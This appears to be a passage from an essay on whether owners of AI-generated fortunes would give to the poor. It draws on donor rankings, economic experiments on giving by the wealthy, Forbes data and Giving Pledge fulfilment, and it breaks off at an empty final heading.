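Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, thought that concern about rank was already holding back charity. According to Time, he told the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd in 1996 that the Forbes 400, a yearly list of the richest Americans, was "destroying our country" because rich "skinflints" hoarded their money for fear of slipping down it. In *My Ted Talk*, Dowd (2026) recalls that Turner, who had given $200 million to charity two years earlier, said he understood the fear. He proposed a list of the biggest givers, with an "Ebenezer Scrooge Prize" to embarrass the stingiest billionaires.

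A few weeks after the column, Tobias (1996) explained the logic in *Ted Turner's Magnificent Solution*. People on the Forbes list are mostly fierce competitors who see a large gift as a handicap. He guessed that they might give 2% or 3% of their income to keep up appearances, but would think it mad to give half. If owners receive nearly all of the world's income, even this pessimistic guess is close to the 2% in Scott Alexander's argument. Tobias predicted that a ranking of donors would double giving by the richest people within a year or two.

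Several magazines took up Turner's idea. Slate started the Slate 60 in 1996, and Fortune followed with a list of the 25 most generous Americans. By October 1997, Forbes was naming the ten most philanthropic people alongside its list of the richest (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *‘Forbes’: New Rankings of Big Philanthropists*, 1997). Turner had just promised $1 billion to United Nations causes, and he said he would badger others to follow (Usborne, *The Billionaires*).

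The lists may have increased giving, but nobody can say by how much. In the list's 13th year, Slate observed that giving by the wealthy had risen dramatically, but left open whether donors were competing or had better motives. Donors also had more money. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the fortune needed to make that year's Forbes 400 had risen to $475 million, from $415 million a year earlier.

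Turner's own gift didn't lower his rank among the rich. He was 28th on the Forbes list in 1997, with $3.5 billion. About a year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Turner in 2000* put him 15th, with $5 billion. He had spread the payments over ten years, and his remaining fortune grew faster than he gave it away. An AI owner whose shares were rising fast could also give without losing rank.

Generosity can bring status too. Fortune (1998) compared "conspicuous charity" with Range Rovers and Cohiba cigars. A list of donors creates a second contest, in which people rise by giving money away. Only one donor can come first, but the losers' donations still do some good for other people.

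The gifts that win donors status may not be the ones poor people need. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 60% of the gifts on Fortune's list for 1997 went to colleges and universities. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Doing Ted Turner One Better* criticizes the Slate 60 for celebrating gifts to already rich universities and museums, often for buildings named after the donor.

Ranking donors by dollars also lets the very richest win by giving a small share of their wealth. If nobody else gives more than $1 billion, someone with $300 billion can come first by giving slightly more than a third of 1%. Tobias expected lists that also ranked people by the share of their wealth they gave, which would make it harder for the richest to win. Many of the richest people seem content to lose. According to Fortune (2026), only 19 of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025 were on the Forbes 400.

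### Why a joint pledge costs less rank

Suppose three owners have fortunes of $300 billion, $200 billion and $100 billion, and care about how their wealth ranks against each other's. The table compares what happens when only the richest gives away half with what happens when all three give away half.

| | Before | Only the first owner gives half | All three give half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | $300 billion (1st) | $150 billion (2nd) | $150 billion (1st) |
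| Second owner | $200 billion (2nd) | $200 billion (1st) | $100 billion (2nd) |
| Third owner | $100 billion (3rd) | $100 billion (3rd) | $50 billion (3rd) |
| Total given | $0 | $150 billion | $300 billion |

The first owner gives $150 billion whether alone or with the other two, but loses first place only by giving alone. Under the felt-rank formula, giving alone lowers this owner's score from 1 to 0.36, while giving jointly leaves it at 1. The joint gift also raises twice as much for everyone else. So an owner who would refuse to give half alone might agree to if the other two did the same. Another reason for such an agreement, discussed in the last section, is that each owner would also like the others to help the poor.

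Rank is a much weaker obstacle to small gifts. A lone owner stays ahead as long as

share given < 1 − (second fortune / first fortune)

which here is one third. A single gift of 2% would cost the first owner nothing in rank. Repeated gifts are different. If both fortunes grew at the same rate and only the first owner gave away 2% every year, the second would catch up after about 20 years.

An owner could also break a joint pledge. Once the first and third owners have paid, the second can keep $200 billion and take first place. The pledge would work better if everyone paid at the same time, or if each put the money where they couldn't take it back before the others paid. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires jointly promise to give away at least half of their wealth, doesn't make one signer's gift depend on another's.

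A joint pledge also protects rank only among the people who join. If a fourth owner with $160 billion stays out, that owner moves from third place to first when the others halve their fortunes. AI companies compete across borders, so the rival an owner most wants to beat may be the least likely to sign.

To curb positional spending, Frank proposes a charge like those governments put on pollution. A similar charge on the largest fortunes would apply to everyone at the top, so owners would not lose rank by paying it, and they could get ahead by avoiding it only if they moved abroad.

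## What rich people do in experiments on sharing

Economists have tested how wealthy people treat strangers when nothing forces them to share, which surveys and rich lists can't show. They have given people money and watched them divide it.

### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who cannot refuse. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites a pooled analysis of earlier games in which dictators gave away 28% of the money on average, and only 36% gave nothing.

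The ultimatum game adds a rule that the recipient can refuse the offer, in which case neither person gets anything. People often refuse offers below 20% to 30% of the total, so the person dividing the money has a financial reason to offer more. In *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts*, participants with a dollar to divide gave 28 cents as dictators and offered 44 cents when the recipient could refuse.

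Dutch millionaires, by contrast, gave away most of the money in an experiment. Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015), in *Giving behavior of millionaires*, recruited more than 600 clients of a bank, each with over €1 million in liquid wealth, and gave them €100 to divide. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* describes the poor recipients as people with a gross income below €12,500 a year. When the recipients could not refuse, the millionaires gave them about 71% of the money, more than any earlier study had found. The millionaires offered about 64% when the recipients could refuse.

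So the poor recipients got better offers when they had no power to refuse. One explanation is that the right to refuse turns a gift into a negotiation, and people in a negotiation think about what the other side will accept. The experiment can't show what the millionaires were thinking, and they weren't bargaining hard, since 64% is more than twice the size of the offers people usually refuse. But if the explanation is right, an AI owner could give generously to a charity and still fight a tax bill.

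### Does wealth make people selfish?

The millionaires' generosity surprised people partly because psychologists had been reporting that the rich were less generous than everyone else. *Having less, giving more* (Piff, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) describes four studies in which people of lower social class behaved more generously. For example, they gave a stranger more points in a dictator game and spent more time helping a lab partner who had arrived late. Piff and colleagues suggested that people with little money are more attentive to others because they depend on them.

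Piff and a partly different team followed this in 2012 with seven studies of unethical behaviour. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017) summarises them as finding that higher-status people were more likely to break the law while driving, lie in negotiations and cheat to improve their chances of winning.

These results have not held up well. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, point out that the 2010 studies had between 81 and 155 participants each. They also cite Gregory Francis's calculation that, even if the effect were real, studies with the 2012 paper's sample sizes would produce seven significant results out of seven only about 2% of the time. This suggests that weaker results went unpublished.

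Korndörfer and colleagues then ran eight studies using large, representative surveys, mainly from Germany and the United States. People of higher social class were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger percentage of their income. They also volunteered more, and in a game with 1,421 players they were more trusting of strangers and more trustworthy. None of the eight studies showed the negative effect of class that Piff's work predicted.

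American charity figures seem consistent with this once households that gave nothing are counted, although poor donors give a larger share of their income than rich donors do. The working paper *Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2017) cites figures in which 30% of households with incomes under $15,000 gave to charity, and those that did gave 3.6% of their income. Among households with incomes above $200,000, 91% gave, at an average of 1.8%. Including households that gave nothing, the average was roughly 0.30 × 3.6%, or 1.1%, for the poorer group and 0.91 × 1.8%, or 1.6%, for the richer group.

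Later replications have also mostly failed to support Piff's findings. Two attempts to repeat the 2012 results failed, and *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* reports no evidence that higher-class people were more likely to deceive others in a hypothetical negotiation, and in most samples they were less likely to do so.

Rich people may exaggerate their good deeds in surveys. *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) avoided this problem by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers wore postal uniforms and delivered envelopes to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. Half of the 360 households were rich, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half were poor, with about €27,000. The envelopes were semi-transparent, so anyone could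 read the card inside, from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, and see that he had enclosed €5 or €20. Some envelopes held cash, and others held a bank transfer card that only Joost could use, so the household gained nothing by keeping it. In a separate test, the researchers offered households €20 to post an envelope.

| What the household received | Rich households that posted it | Poor households that posted it |
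|---|---|---|
| Joost's envelope with a bank transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Joost's envelope with cash | 77% | 28% |
| An envelope with a €20 reward for posting it | 69% | 60% |

The last row makes it unlikely that poor households simply had trouble with the post. Poor households posted more envelopes when they were paid, but rich households posted fewer for a €20 reward than when they were helping a stranger for no reward.

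The researchers have explained the gap between rich and poor in two ways, one bolder than the other. The 2017 working paper used a simple model, in which a household returns the transfer card if

α − p(w + 1) > 0

where α is its concern for others, w is the number of weeks since payday, and p is the financial pressure that builds up each week. Poor households returned fewer transfer cards as payday receded, while rich households showed no such decline. After allowing for this pressure, Andreoni and colleagues estimated α at 0.85 for the poor and 0.78 for the rich, a difference that could easily be chance. They concluded that the rich and the poor care equally about others, and that the rich simply have more money.

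That conclusion depends heavily on the model. α describes a household under no pressure, and the model assumes that poor households are under some pressure even in the week they are paid. So the estimate comes from extending a straight line one week beyond the data. The 2021 version is more careful. In the raw figures, rich households were 113% more likely than poor ones to return an envelope. Adjusting for cash, time since payday and distance to a mailbox reduced this to 48%, and Andreoni and colleagues say their data can't identify what causes the rest, which could be education or social status, for instance. Another lost-letter study, *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, linked return rates to a suburb's levels of education and occupation rather than to its economic resources.

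Posting somebody else's letter is also very different from giving away your own money. Households returned Joost's envelope about as often when it held €5 as when it held €20, which the working paper takes as a sign that they weren't motivated by concern for his welfare. The households may just have thought that decent people return lost post.

Given this evidence, it would be surprising if wealth made AI owners worse people. It is less clear whether extreme inequality changes this. Andreoni and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which high earners were less generous where inequality was high, and a 2019 study that found no such pattern. These samples provide little evidence about billionaires.

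### Larger sums

Most dictator games involve small sums. Larney and colleagues combined experiments that had varied the amount at stake, with 3,233 participants. In the median dictator game, the high stake was only $20. Raising the stake made dictators give a slightly smaller share, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but made almost no difference to offers in the ultimatum game.

The effect in dictator games seemed to grow with the gap between the stakes:

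fall in share given (in standard deviations) = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake / low stake)

A stake 100 times larger would therefore lower giving by 0.44 standard deviations. The formula fails at stakes far smaller than an AI fortune. Raising the stake from $10 to $1 billion would lower giving by 1.9 standard deviations. If the spread is like that in the one-dollar game above, that is about 55 percentage points, which is more than the 28% the average dictator gives.

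Experiments with more money suggest that people give a smaller share as the stakes rise, but still give. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked people to commit a share of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The share fell as the prize rose from €5 to €1,000, but people still promised about 20% of €1,000, roughly a month's salary for someone their age. Promises of half the prize were about equally common at every prize level. Promises of the whole prize, the most common choice in experiments of this kind, disappeared as the prize rose. The Dutch millionaires' 71% is therefore a less reliable guide to how they would divide a sum that mattered to them.

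The largest gifts in this literature came from two wealthy donors, who gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports that recipients spent over $6,400 on average on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700, or 17% of the gift, that went to charity. The charity figure is the better guide to sharing with strangers, because the larger figure can include spending on friends and family.

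The recipients also had to spend the money within three months, according to Säde Stenlund, who worked on the project, in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *can spending decisions impact wellbeing*. People may give less when they are free to save, and an AI owner can keep a windfall invested for decades.

Dwyer and colleagues expected people to be more generous in public, so they asked half of the recipients to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. Generous spending was similar in both groups. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the public group gave $1,954 to charity and the private group $1,440. In a study of 200 people, that gap could be chance or a real effect. Both groups knew they would have to report their choices to the researchers.

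What counts as a large sum also depends on what people compare it with. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied the television show *Golden Balls*, where two contestants each secretly choose whether to share a jackpot or try to take it all. The jackpots averaged over $20,000. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over what the researchers call "big peanuts", sums that most people would take seriously but that looked tiny next to the other amounts in the show. An owner with a trillion dollars might see 2% of it as small in the same way, which would help the optimists' case.

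High stakes affect recipients too. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen and colleagues, 2011), people in northeast India played the game for up to 20,000 rupees, about 200 days' wages. With that much at stake, recipients almost never refused low offers, because even a small share was a lot of money. People offered 1% of an enormous AI windfall would be in the same position, and might be unable to afford to refuse even if they thought the division outrageous.

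### What elites think is fair

Generosity also depends on what people believe others are owed. *The distributional preferences of an elite* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2015) tested students at Yale Law School, many of whom go on to powerful jobs. The students played a dictator game in which each dollar they gave up brought the other person sometimes several dollars and sometimes only a few cents.

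The changing price separates two traits that an ordinary dictator game mixes together. The researchers described each person's choices with the formula

utility = [a × ownʳ + (1 − a) × otherʳ]^(1/r)

where "own" and "other" are the two people's payoffs. Someone with a = 1 is entirely selfish, and someone with a = ½ counts the other person equally. The number r shows whether the person cares more about equality or about the total. Suppose that two fair-minded people each have $100, and every dollar given up brings the recipient $3. The one who wants equality gives $25, so that both sides end with $75. The one who wants the largest total gives everything, because $300 is more than $100. If a dollar given up brings only 33 cents, the first gives $75 to leave both sides with $25, and the second gives nothing.

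The Yale students were more selfish than a broad sample of Americans. About four in five put the total payout ahead of equality, compared with about half of the broader sample. Students who cared more about equality in the experiment were also more likely to take jobs at nonprofit organisations.

An AI owner who thinks like most of these students might be very generous or not generous at all, depending on whether they measure a gift's value in wellbeing or in money. A dollar does far more for a poor person than for a billionaire, so an owner who cares about total wellbeing would see giving as well worth it. But an owner who cares about total money might see a gift as waste if the same dollar would grow at 20% a year inside the company.

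Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2023), in *Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, studied Americans in the top 5%. Participants decided how to divide earnings between two other people, so they had nothing to gain by being unfair. The wealthy group accepted more inequality than other Americans did. The difference came mainly from people who had become rich during their lives, as many AI founders have, rather than from those born into wealth. Even if such people aren't greedy, they may share little because they think people should mostly keep what they make.

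### From €100 to an AI fortune

The sums in these experiments cost rich people almost nothing. For someone with €1 million, giving away 71% of €100 costs 0.007% of their wealth. For a founder with $200 billion, the same share would be $14 million, while 2% would be $4 billion, nearly 300 times as much. The experiments therefore probably overstate how readily owners would give up a serious share of their wealth, although the "big peanuts" result suggests that the bias is smaller for a gift of 2% than for a gift of half.

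Experimenters also make giving easier. They choose a recipient who is plainly poor, present the choice and ask for an answer on the spot. An AI owner can go for years without facing such a choice, and has to pick among billions of possible recipients. This difference probably makes people look more generous in experiments than they are in ordinary life. People who agree to take part in a study may also be more helpful than those who ignore the invitation, which would exaggerate generosity further.

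Being watched probably has the same effect, but the comparison is less simple. Smeets and colleagues worked with the millionaires' own bank, and even people who expect anonymity may want to look good to a researcher. But famous founders are watched far more closely than participants in an experiment. Their large gifts make headlines, so wanting a good reputation might lead them to give more than the experiments suggest, though it would have less effect on gifts that nobody notices.

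The origin of the money may matter most. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, dictators who had doubled their budget by luck gave away about 37%, compared with about 27% for those whose budget stayed the same. People give less when they have earned the money. In *Hardnosed the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had some participants earn their stake by answering test questions. Fewer than one in five dictators gave nothing when the researchers handed them the money, but at least 70% gave nothing when they had earned it. When the researchers also couldn't tell who had given what, about 95% gave nothing. Founders who think they earned their fortunes may be closer to the dictators who earned their stake than to the Dutch millionaires, who were given €100.

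The experiments may understate how willing people would be to share an AI fortune, because the sums involved are small. A €100 gift can't change a poor person's life, let alone end a famine. People who keep a small sum because giving it would achieve little might choose differently if they could give enough to do either.

People's sense of who deserves what can also change with time. In *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?*, participants received large and very unequal sums and then played the ultimatum game repeatedly. They showed some concern for fairness at first, but over the rounds the rich players came to feel they deserved their position and grew more selfish, and the poor players came to tolerate this. If AI owners change in the same way, they will be most willing to share before the windfall arrives.

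## What billionaires give, and whether they keep the Giving Pledge

Billionaires can choose at any time to share fortunes far larger than the €100 that experimenters could ask rich people to divide. Since 2020, Forbes has scored the giving of the people on the Forbes 400.

The billionaires on the Forbes 400 list keep nearly all of their wealth. In September 2026 Forbes put their lifetime giving at 4% of their wealth, down from 4.6% in 2025 and a little under 6% in 2023. The share fell mainly because their fortunes grew. *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire* (Mark, 2026) reports that those fortunes rose by $1.4 trillion, or 21%, in the year before the newest list. If none of the 400 had given anything that year, growth alone would have cut the share from 4.6% to about 3.8%.

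Forbes counts only money that has been paid out, not promises or money sitting in a donor's own foundation, according to its 2025 article, reprinted by Graphic Online. That year, 74% of the Forbes 400 had given less than 5% of their wealth, the highest share since the scoring began. Forbes found no information on 31 people. Some of them may give in secret, but they would need to have given enormous sums to noticeably change the $319 billion total.

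Still, 4% is about what the optimistic argument requires. In Scott Alexander's example, owners must give roughly 2% of the world's income, which is 4% of theirs if they receive half of it. Most large fortunes consist of gains the owner has made and not spent, so 4% of lifetime wealth is roughly 4% of lifetime gains. But most of the 4% given today comes from a few people, and much of it goes to causes other than poverty.

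### A few donors do most of the giving

The 25 most generous Americans had given $275 billion by the end of 2025, according to TBS's *America's most generous givers*. The whole Forbes 400 had given $319 billion a few months earlier. The lists don't match exactly, because some big donors are no longer rich enough for the 400. But excluding the 25, the others' lifetime giving comes to around 1% of their wealth.

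Giving is concentrated even among the 25. Warren Buffett gave $68.3 billion, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates gave $52.6 billion, and MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, gave $26.4 billion (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*). Together they gave more than half of the $275 billion. Of the 12 richest Americans, only Buffett had given more than 10% of his fortune. Forbes put the shares at 31.87% for Buffett, 1.85% for Bezos and 0.06% for Elon Musk (ProPakistani, 2026).

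Scott shows how fast a willing donor can give money away. She has given away more than three quarters of the Amazon stock she received in her divorce. In 2025 she gave $7 billion, about a third of the value of all very large gifts in the United States that year (Lake 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*). The investor George Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune. Chuck Feeney, who died in 2023, gave away his entire fortune of about $8 billion and closed his foundation when the money was gone.

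Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller gave on a similar scale a century ago. *Our Billionaire Philanthropists* (Bustillos, 2012) discusses an 1889 essay in which Carnegie argued that a rich man should live modestly and treat the rest of his wealth as a trust fund for the community. Carnegie gave away about $350 million, roughly nine tenths of his fortune, before he died in 1919. Rockefeller gave about $540 million and also passed hundreds of millions to his son. Carnegie had sold his steel company in 1901, so he didn't need to keep shares to control it, whereas most AI founders still run their companies.

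If a handful of people own most of the AI economy, the average generosity of billionaires may be a poor guide to how much those owners give. If five owners were drawn at random from the Forbes 400, and all 25 top donors were on that list, the chance that none of the five was a top donor would be about 72%. AI owners won't be a random draw, but with so few of them, whether one owner gives like Scott or like Musk could decide how much the rest of the world receives.

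### The Giving Pledge and how researchers scored it

Gates, French Gates and Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills, but they can revoke the pledge without legal penalty. Anthropic's founders have made a similar promise to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's filing also describes it as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

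*The Giving Pledge at 15* (July 2025), from the Institute for Policy Studies, is the fullest check on whether signers keep their word. The Institute is a left-leaning think tank in Washington. Its researchers want higher taxes on wealth and call the pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable, and not our ticket to a fairer, better future", but they have published their data, so critics can check the calculations.

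By then 256 individuals, couples or families had signed, 194 of them American. The pledge hasn't spread much among the people it targets. American signers made up about 14% of the country's billionaires in 2010 and almost 13% in 2025.

The 57 Americans who signed the pledge in 2010 have had the most time to give. Fourteen have died. Eleven are alive but no longer billionaires, seven mainly because they gave so much away and four mainly because they lost money or left their companies. The other 32 are still billionaires, with a combined $908 billion. Their wealth has grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation, and only three are poorer than when they signed.

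The 283% figure makes the signers look worse than they are, because it leaves out everyone who gave or lost enough to drop below a billion dollars. But even in the full group of 57, few have given half.

To decide who had kept the pledge, the Institute used a simple ratio:

fulfilment = total given / (current wealth + total given)

It adds the gifts back to the donor's current wealth because the donor would still have that money if they hadn't given it. A signer passes at 50%. Only one living signer from 2010 did, the couple Laura and John Arnold, who had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left:

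4.76 / (2.93 + 4.76) = 62%

The Institute's figures also imply what share the 32 billionaires have given as a group. A signer with wealth W who has already given G must give another (W − G)/2 to reach half of their wealth and gifts combined. The 32 have $908 billion, and the Institute estimates that they would have to give $367 billion more. They must therefore have given about $174 billion so far, which is 16% of the combined total.

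That is well above the 4% or 5% for the Forbes 400, but it doesn't show that the pledge works. The Institute counts gifts to a donor's own foundation, while Forbes counts the money only when the foundation pays it out. The 32 also include Buffett and Gates, who had begun giving on a huge scale before the pledge existed. People who already plan to give are more likely to sign, so signers would probably have given more than other billionaires even without the pledge.

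The formula penalizes people who give early. Suppose someone with $10 billion gives away $5 billion at once, and the other $5 billion grows to $20 billion. They gave half of what they had when they signed, but their score is now 5/25, or 20%. If they had kept all $10 billion until it grew to $40 billion and then given away half, they would have passed. The early gift might have done more good, since the charity could have spent or invested it in the meantime, but the formula doesn't account for this.

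Among the 22 signers who have died, the Institute counts 8 who gave at least half their wealth, including gifts from their estates. It counts 13 others who gave less than half, which leaves one person missing, so it may have counted Feeney separately. The share who gave at least half is therefore 8 or 9 out of 22, or about 40%, and it could rise because some estates are still paying out. The Institute's wealth figures also conflict, since it puts the combined wealth of 14 of the dead signers at $59 billion and that of all 22 at only $43.4 billion.

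Forty percent is a poor rate for keeping a promise that people could fulfill in their wills, when they no longer had any use for the money. The rate comes from a small sample of mostly older fortunes, and several more large estates could change it.

### What the pledge's defenders can say

Signers can wait until death to give the half they promised, so a living signer who has given 16% hasn't broken the pledge. Many also became far richer than they could have expected when they signed. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's wealth, for example, has grown by more than 4,000% since 2010, and few people could give away billions well as quickly as the couple gained them.

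Buffett's estate is the largest test of this defence so far. He died on 1 December 2026, aged 96. Hanson (2026), in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*, puts his remaining fortune at about $157.5 billion and his lifetime gifts of shares at $66 billion or more. By the Institute's formula, he had given away about 30% of his wealth when he died, and that share will rise to nearly 100% if his estate follows his plan.

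Warren Buffett's pledge still stands, but much about it has changed. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) wrote that more than 99% of his wealth would go to philanthropy. He wanted charities to spend the proceeds within ten years of his estate being settled, rather than hold them in endowments. The current plan moves the shares to four family foundations by the end of 2034 but sets no deadline for spending the money. *Where Warren Buffett's $157B fortune goes next* (Sorace, 2026) explains that his three children must agree unanimously on the gifts.

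Buffett also changed who receives his money. He had made what *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026) describes as a lifetime commitment to that foundation. He stopped giving to it in 2026, after donating $48 billion, while Gates was facing questions about his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Gates Foundation works largely on health and poverty in poor countries, and the family foundations have their own priorities. A promise to give to charity in general wouldn't protect any particular group that had come to rely on the money.

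Buffett wrote in his letter that spending more than 1% of his wealth on himself and his family would make them no happier, and that they would "give up nothing we need or want" by giving the rest. This fits the optimistic argument that the very rich become satiated. But he still held about 70% of the money when he died. An AI founder who is 40 today and follows his example could keep the promise in full and still hold most of the fortune until the 2080s.

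Giving at death can take even longer. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and also signed the pledge in 2010, died in 2018. His estate paid out a $3.1 billion bequest seven years later, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026).

The pledge has also lost some of its prestige, which matters because only reputation holds signers to it. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, has been attacking it, and *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him calling it an "Epstein-adjacent fake boomer club". French Gates, by contrast, says signers haven't given enough.

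Some billionaires outside the pledge still give large amounts. The businessman Denny Sanford lost his place on it in 2023, after police investigated him over alleged possession of child pornography. Prosecutors declined to charge him. He was still the 14th largest American donor of 2025, according to Fortune. Soros, who never signed, has given away a much larger share of his wealth than most people who did.

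### Why fortunes outrun gifts

Some signers may have meant what they said and fallen behind anyway. Suppose an owner starts with $100 billion, earns 10% a year, and gives away 4% of the fortune at the end of each year. Each year multiplies the fortune by

1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056

so after 15 years it is 100 × 1.056¹⁵, or about $226 billion. By then the owner has given away about $99 billion, almost as much as the whole original fortune, and is more than twice as rich as at the start. The table shows the result for other rates of giving, with the score each owner would get under the Institute's formula.

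| Share given each year | Fortune after 15 years | Total given | Fulfilment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $418 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 1% | $359 billion | $32 billion | 8% |
| 4% | $226 billion | $99 billion | 30% |
| 7% | $141 billion | $136 billion | 49% |
| 10% | $86 billion | $154 billion | 64% |

An owner needs to give a little over 7% every year to meet the pledge after 15 years. Few billionaires give close to that much. Business Insider reported a calculation by the economist Gabriel Zucman that the ten richest Americans gave an average of 0.94% of their net worth in 2018, with three of them giving 0.0%.

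To stop a fortune from growing at all, the owner must give

share given each year = r / (1 + r)

where r is the yearly return. At a return of 10% that is 9.1%. If AI pushed returns up to 50%, it would be a third of the fortune every year. Owners would have to find good uses for money at a speed no donor has ever managed, and those who gave at a pace that now seems generous would get richer faster than ever.

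Recipients can benefit when a fortune grows. The owner who gives 4% a year hands over $4.4 billion in the first year and more than twice that in the fifteenth. Someone who waits 15 years and then gives everything has $418 billion to give, far more than any of the others. An owner can therefore defend waiting if they do eventually give and the people they mean to help can wait too, but workers who lose their jobs early in the transition can't.

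SSIR's *Slow Philanthropy* examines why so many very rich people give far less than they say they want to. Part of the reason may be that they think in dollars rather than in shares of their wealth. A gift of $1 billion feels enormous, but a founder with $200 billion who gives that much every year is giving away half a percent of their fortune annually.

### Where gifts wait

A billionaire's gift often goes first to an organisation that the same billionaire controls. The Institute estimates that the 2010 signers have given about $206 billion, 80% of it to private foundations. At least $5 billion more went to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and have no yearly payout requirement. The Institute thinks the true amount given to these funds is higher, because donors don't have to report all such gifts.

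*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same Institute, looked at the 144 American foundations with more than $1 billion each. Their median payout in 2024 was 5.1%, so most seem to treat the legal minimum of about 5% as a target. Foundations earned an average return of 7.2% a year over five years. At those rates, for every dollar the donor put in, a foundation would give away about 93 cents in its first 15 years and still hold $1.29.

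The 44 foundations of the living 2010 Giving Pledge signers paid out a median of 9.2% in 2023, nearly twice the rate of the big foundations as a whole. This counts in the signers' favour, though the Institute reports the figure with little comment.

Donor-advised funds are harder to judge. Collins and colleagues complain that four of the largest sponsors held $6.84 for every dollar they paid out in grants. That is a payout of about 15% a year, three times that of the big foundations. But it is an average over many accounts, and the law lets any one of them pay out nothing for decades. The four sponsors' assets have also grown about 64% faster than their grants since 2017.

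The Musk Foundation shows how far a donor can stretch these rules. It gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, yet its assets grew by more than $1 billion, to about $16 billion. More than $310 million of the year's grants went to The Foundation, another nonprofit that Musk set up, which runs a school near Austin, Texas (Tronco, 2026, *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*). Another $20 million went to a donor-advised fund that he advises. The Musk Foundation has three directors, and Musk, its president, reported working for it about an hour a week.

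Five per cent of $16 billion is $800 million, about twice what the foundation gave. It may not have broken the rule, since foundations can make up a shortfall the following year, but it had been falling behind for years. The Economist found that the foundation was about $400 million short at the end of 2024 and had met its obligations largely by moving money to other nonprofits in Musk's circle, according to *马斯克捐了4亿美元，3.1亿进了自家* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

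Grants to the school count towards the foundation's payout, but the school doesn't have to spend them. In the year to June 2025 it received Tesla shares worth $407.3 million, sold none of them and spent $767,579, according to tax filings cited in Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026). It spent about a fifth of 1% of what it took in. A new school may need years to build up, so some saving is reasonable, but by law the money could stay there indefinitely.

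Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. His foundation's gifts in 2025 came to about 0.05% of his wealth, which Forbes put at $812 billion in November 2026. Most of that wealth is in SpaceX and Tesla shares, and selling a large block might lower the price and weaken his control. But he could give shares directly, as he did in 2021, when he gave his foundation $5.7 billion of Tesla stock.

Bezos has moved faster. He committed the Bezos Earth Fund to grant $10 billion by 2030, and it had granted about $2.4 billion by September 2026. Lin (2026), in *'We may never find out where it goes'*, calculates that this leaves $7.6 billion to grant in roughly four years. The fund would have to give almost $2 billion a year, so the next few years will show whether setting a public deadline makes a donor give faster.

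### How much reaches poor people?

Nobody publishes a good figure for how much billionaire giving reaches poor people directly. Forbes and the Institute record who gave and which organisation received the money, but not how much of it then reached households. The causes donors support give a rough idea. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) says the biggest donors of 2025 mainly supported scientific research, health care, education and climate work. Allen's $3.1 billion went to a fund for science and technology. Michael and Susan Dell gave $975 million for economic mobility, health and urban education, which is closer to helping poor people.

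Direct payments aren't always the best help. A vaccine can do more for a poor child than its cost in cash, and the Gates Foundation has spent much of its money on this kind of work. A new university laboratory might eventually help everyone or only the university. But people who have lost their wages to AI would still need money for rent, which most large donors don't pay for now.

The Musk Foundation gives a little to local poverty relief. In 2025 it gave $5.9 million to Slingshot Memphis, which evaluates anti-poverty programmes, and $9.4 million to a Memphis hospital foundation for patient care, together less than 4% of its giving that year. xAI, Musk's AI company, is expanding its data centres in Memphis, so the company has a reason to want local goodwill.

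If 4% of an AI fortune went to charity and only a tenth of that reached people who had lost their income, they would receive 0.4% of the owners' gains, or 0.2% of world income if the owners received half of it. In an economy 100 times today's size, that 0.2% would still equal a fifth of everything the world produces now, or about $2,500 a year for each person alive today. In an economy ten times today's size, it would be about $250 a year for each person.

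### Why they give

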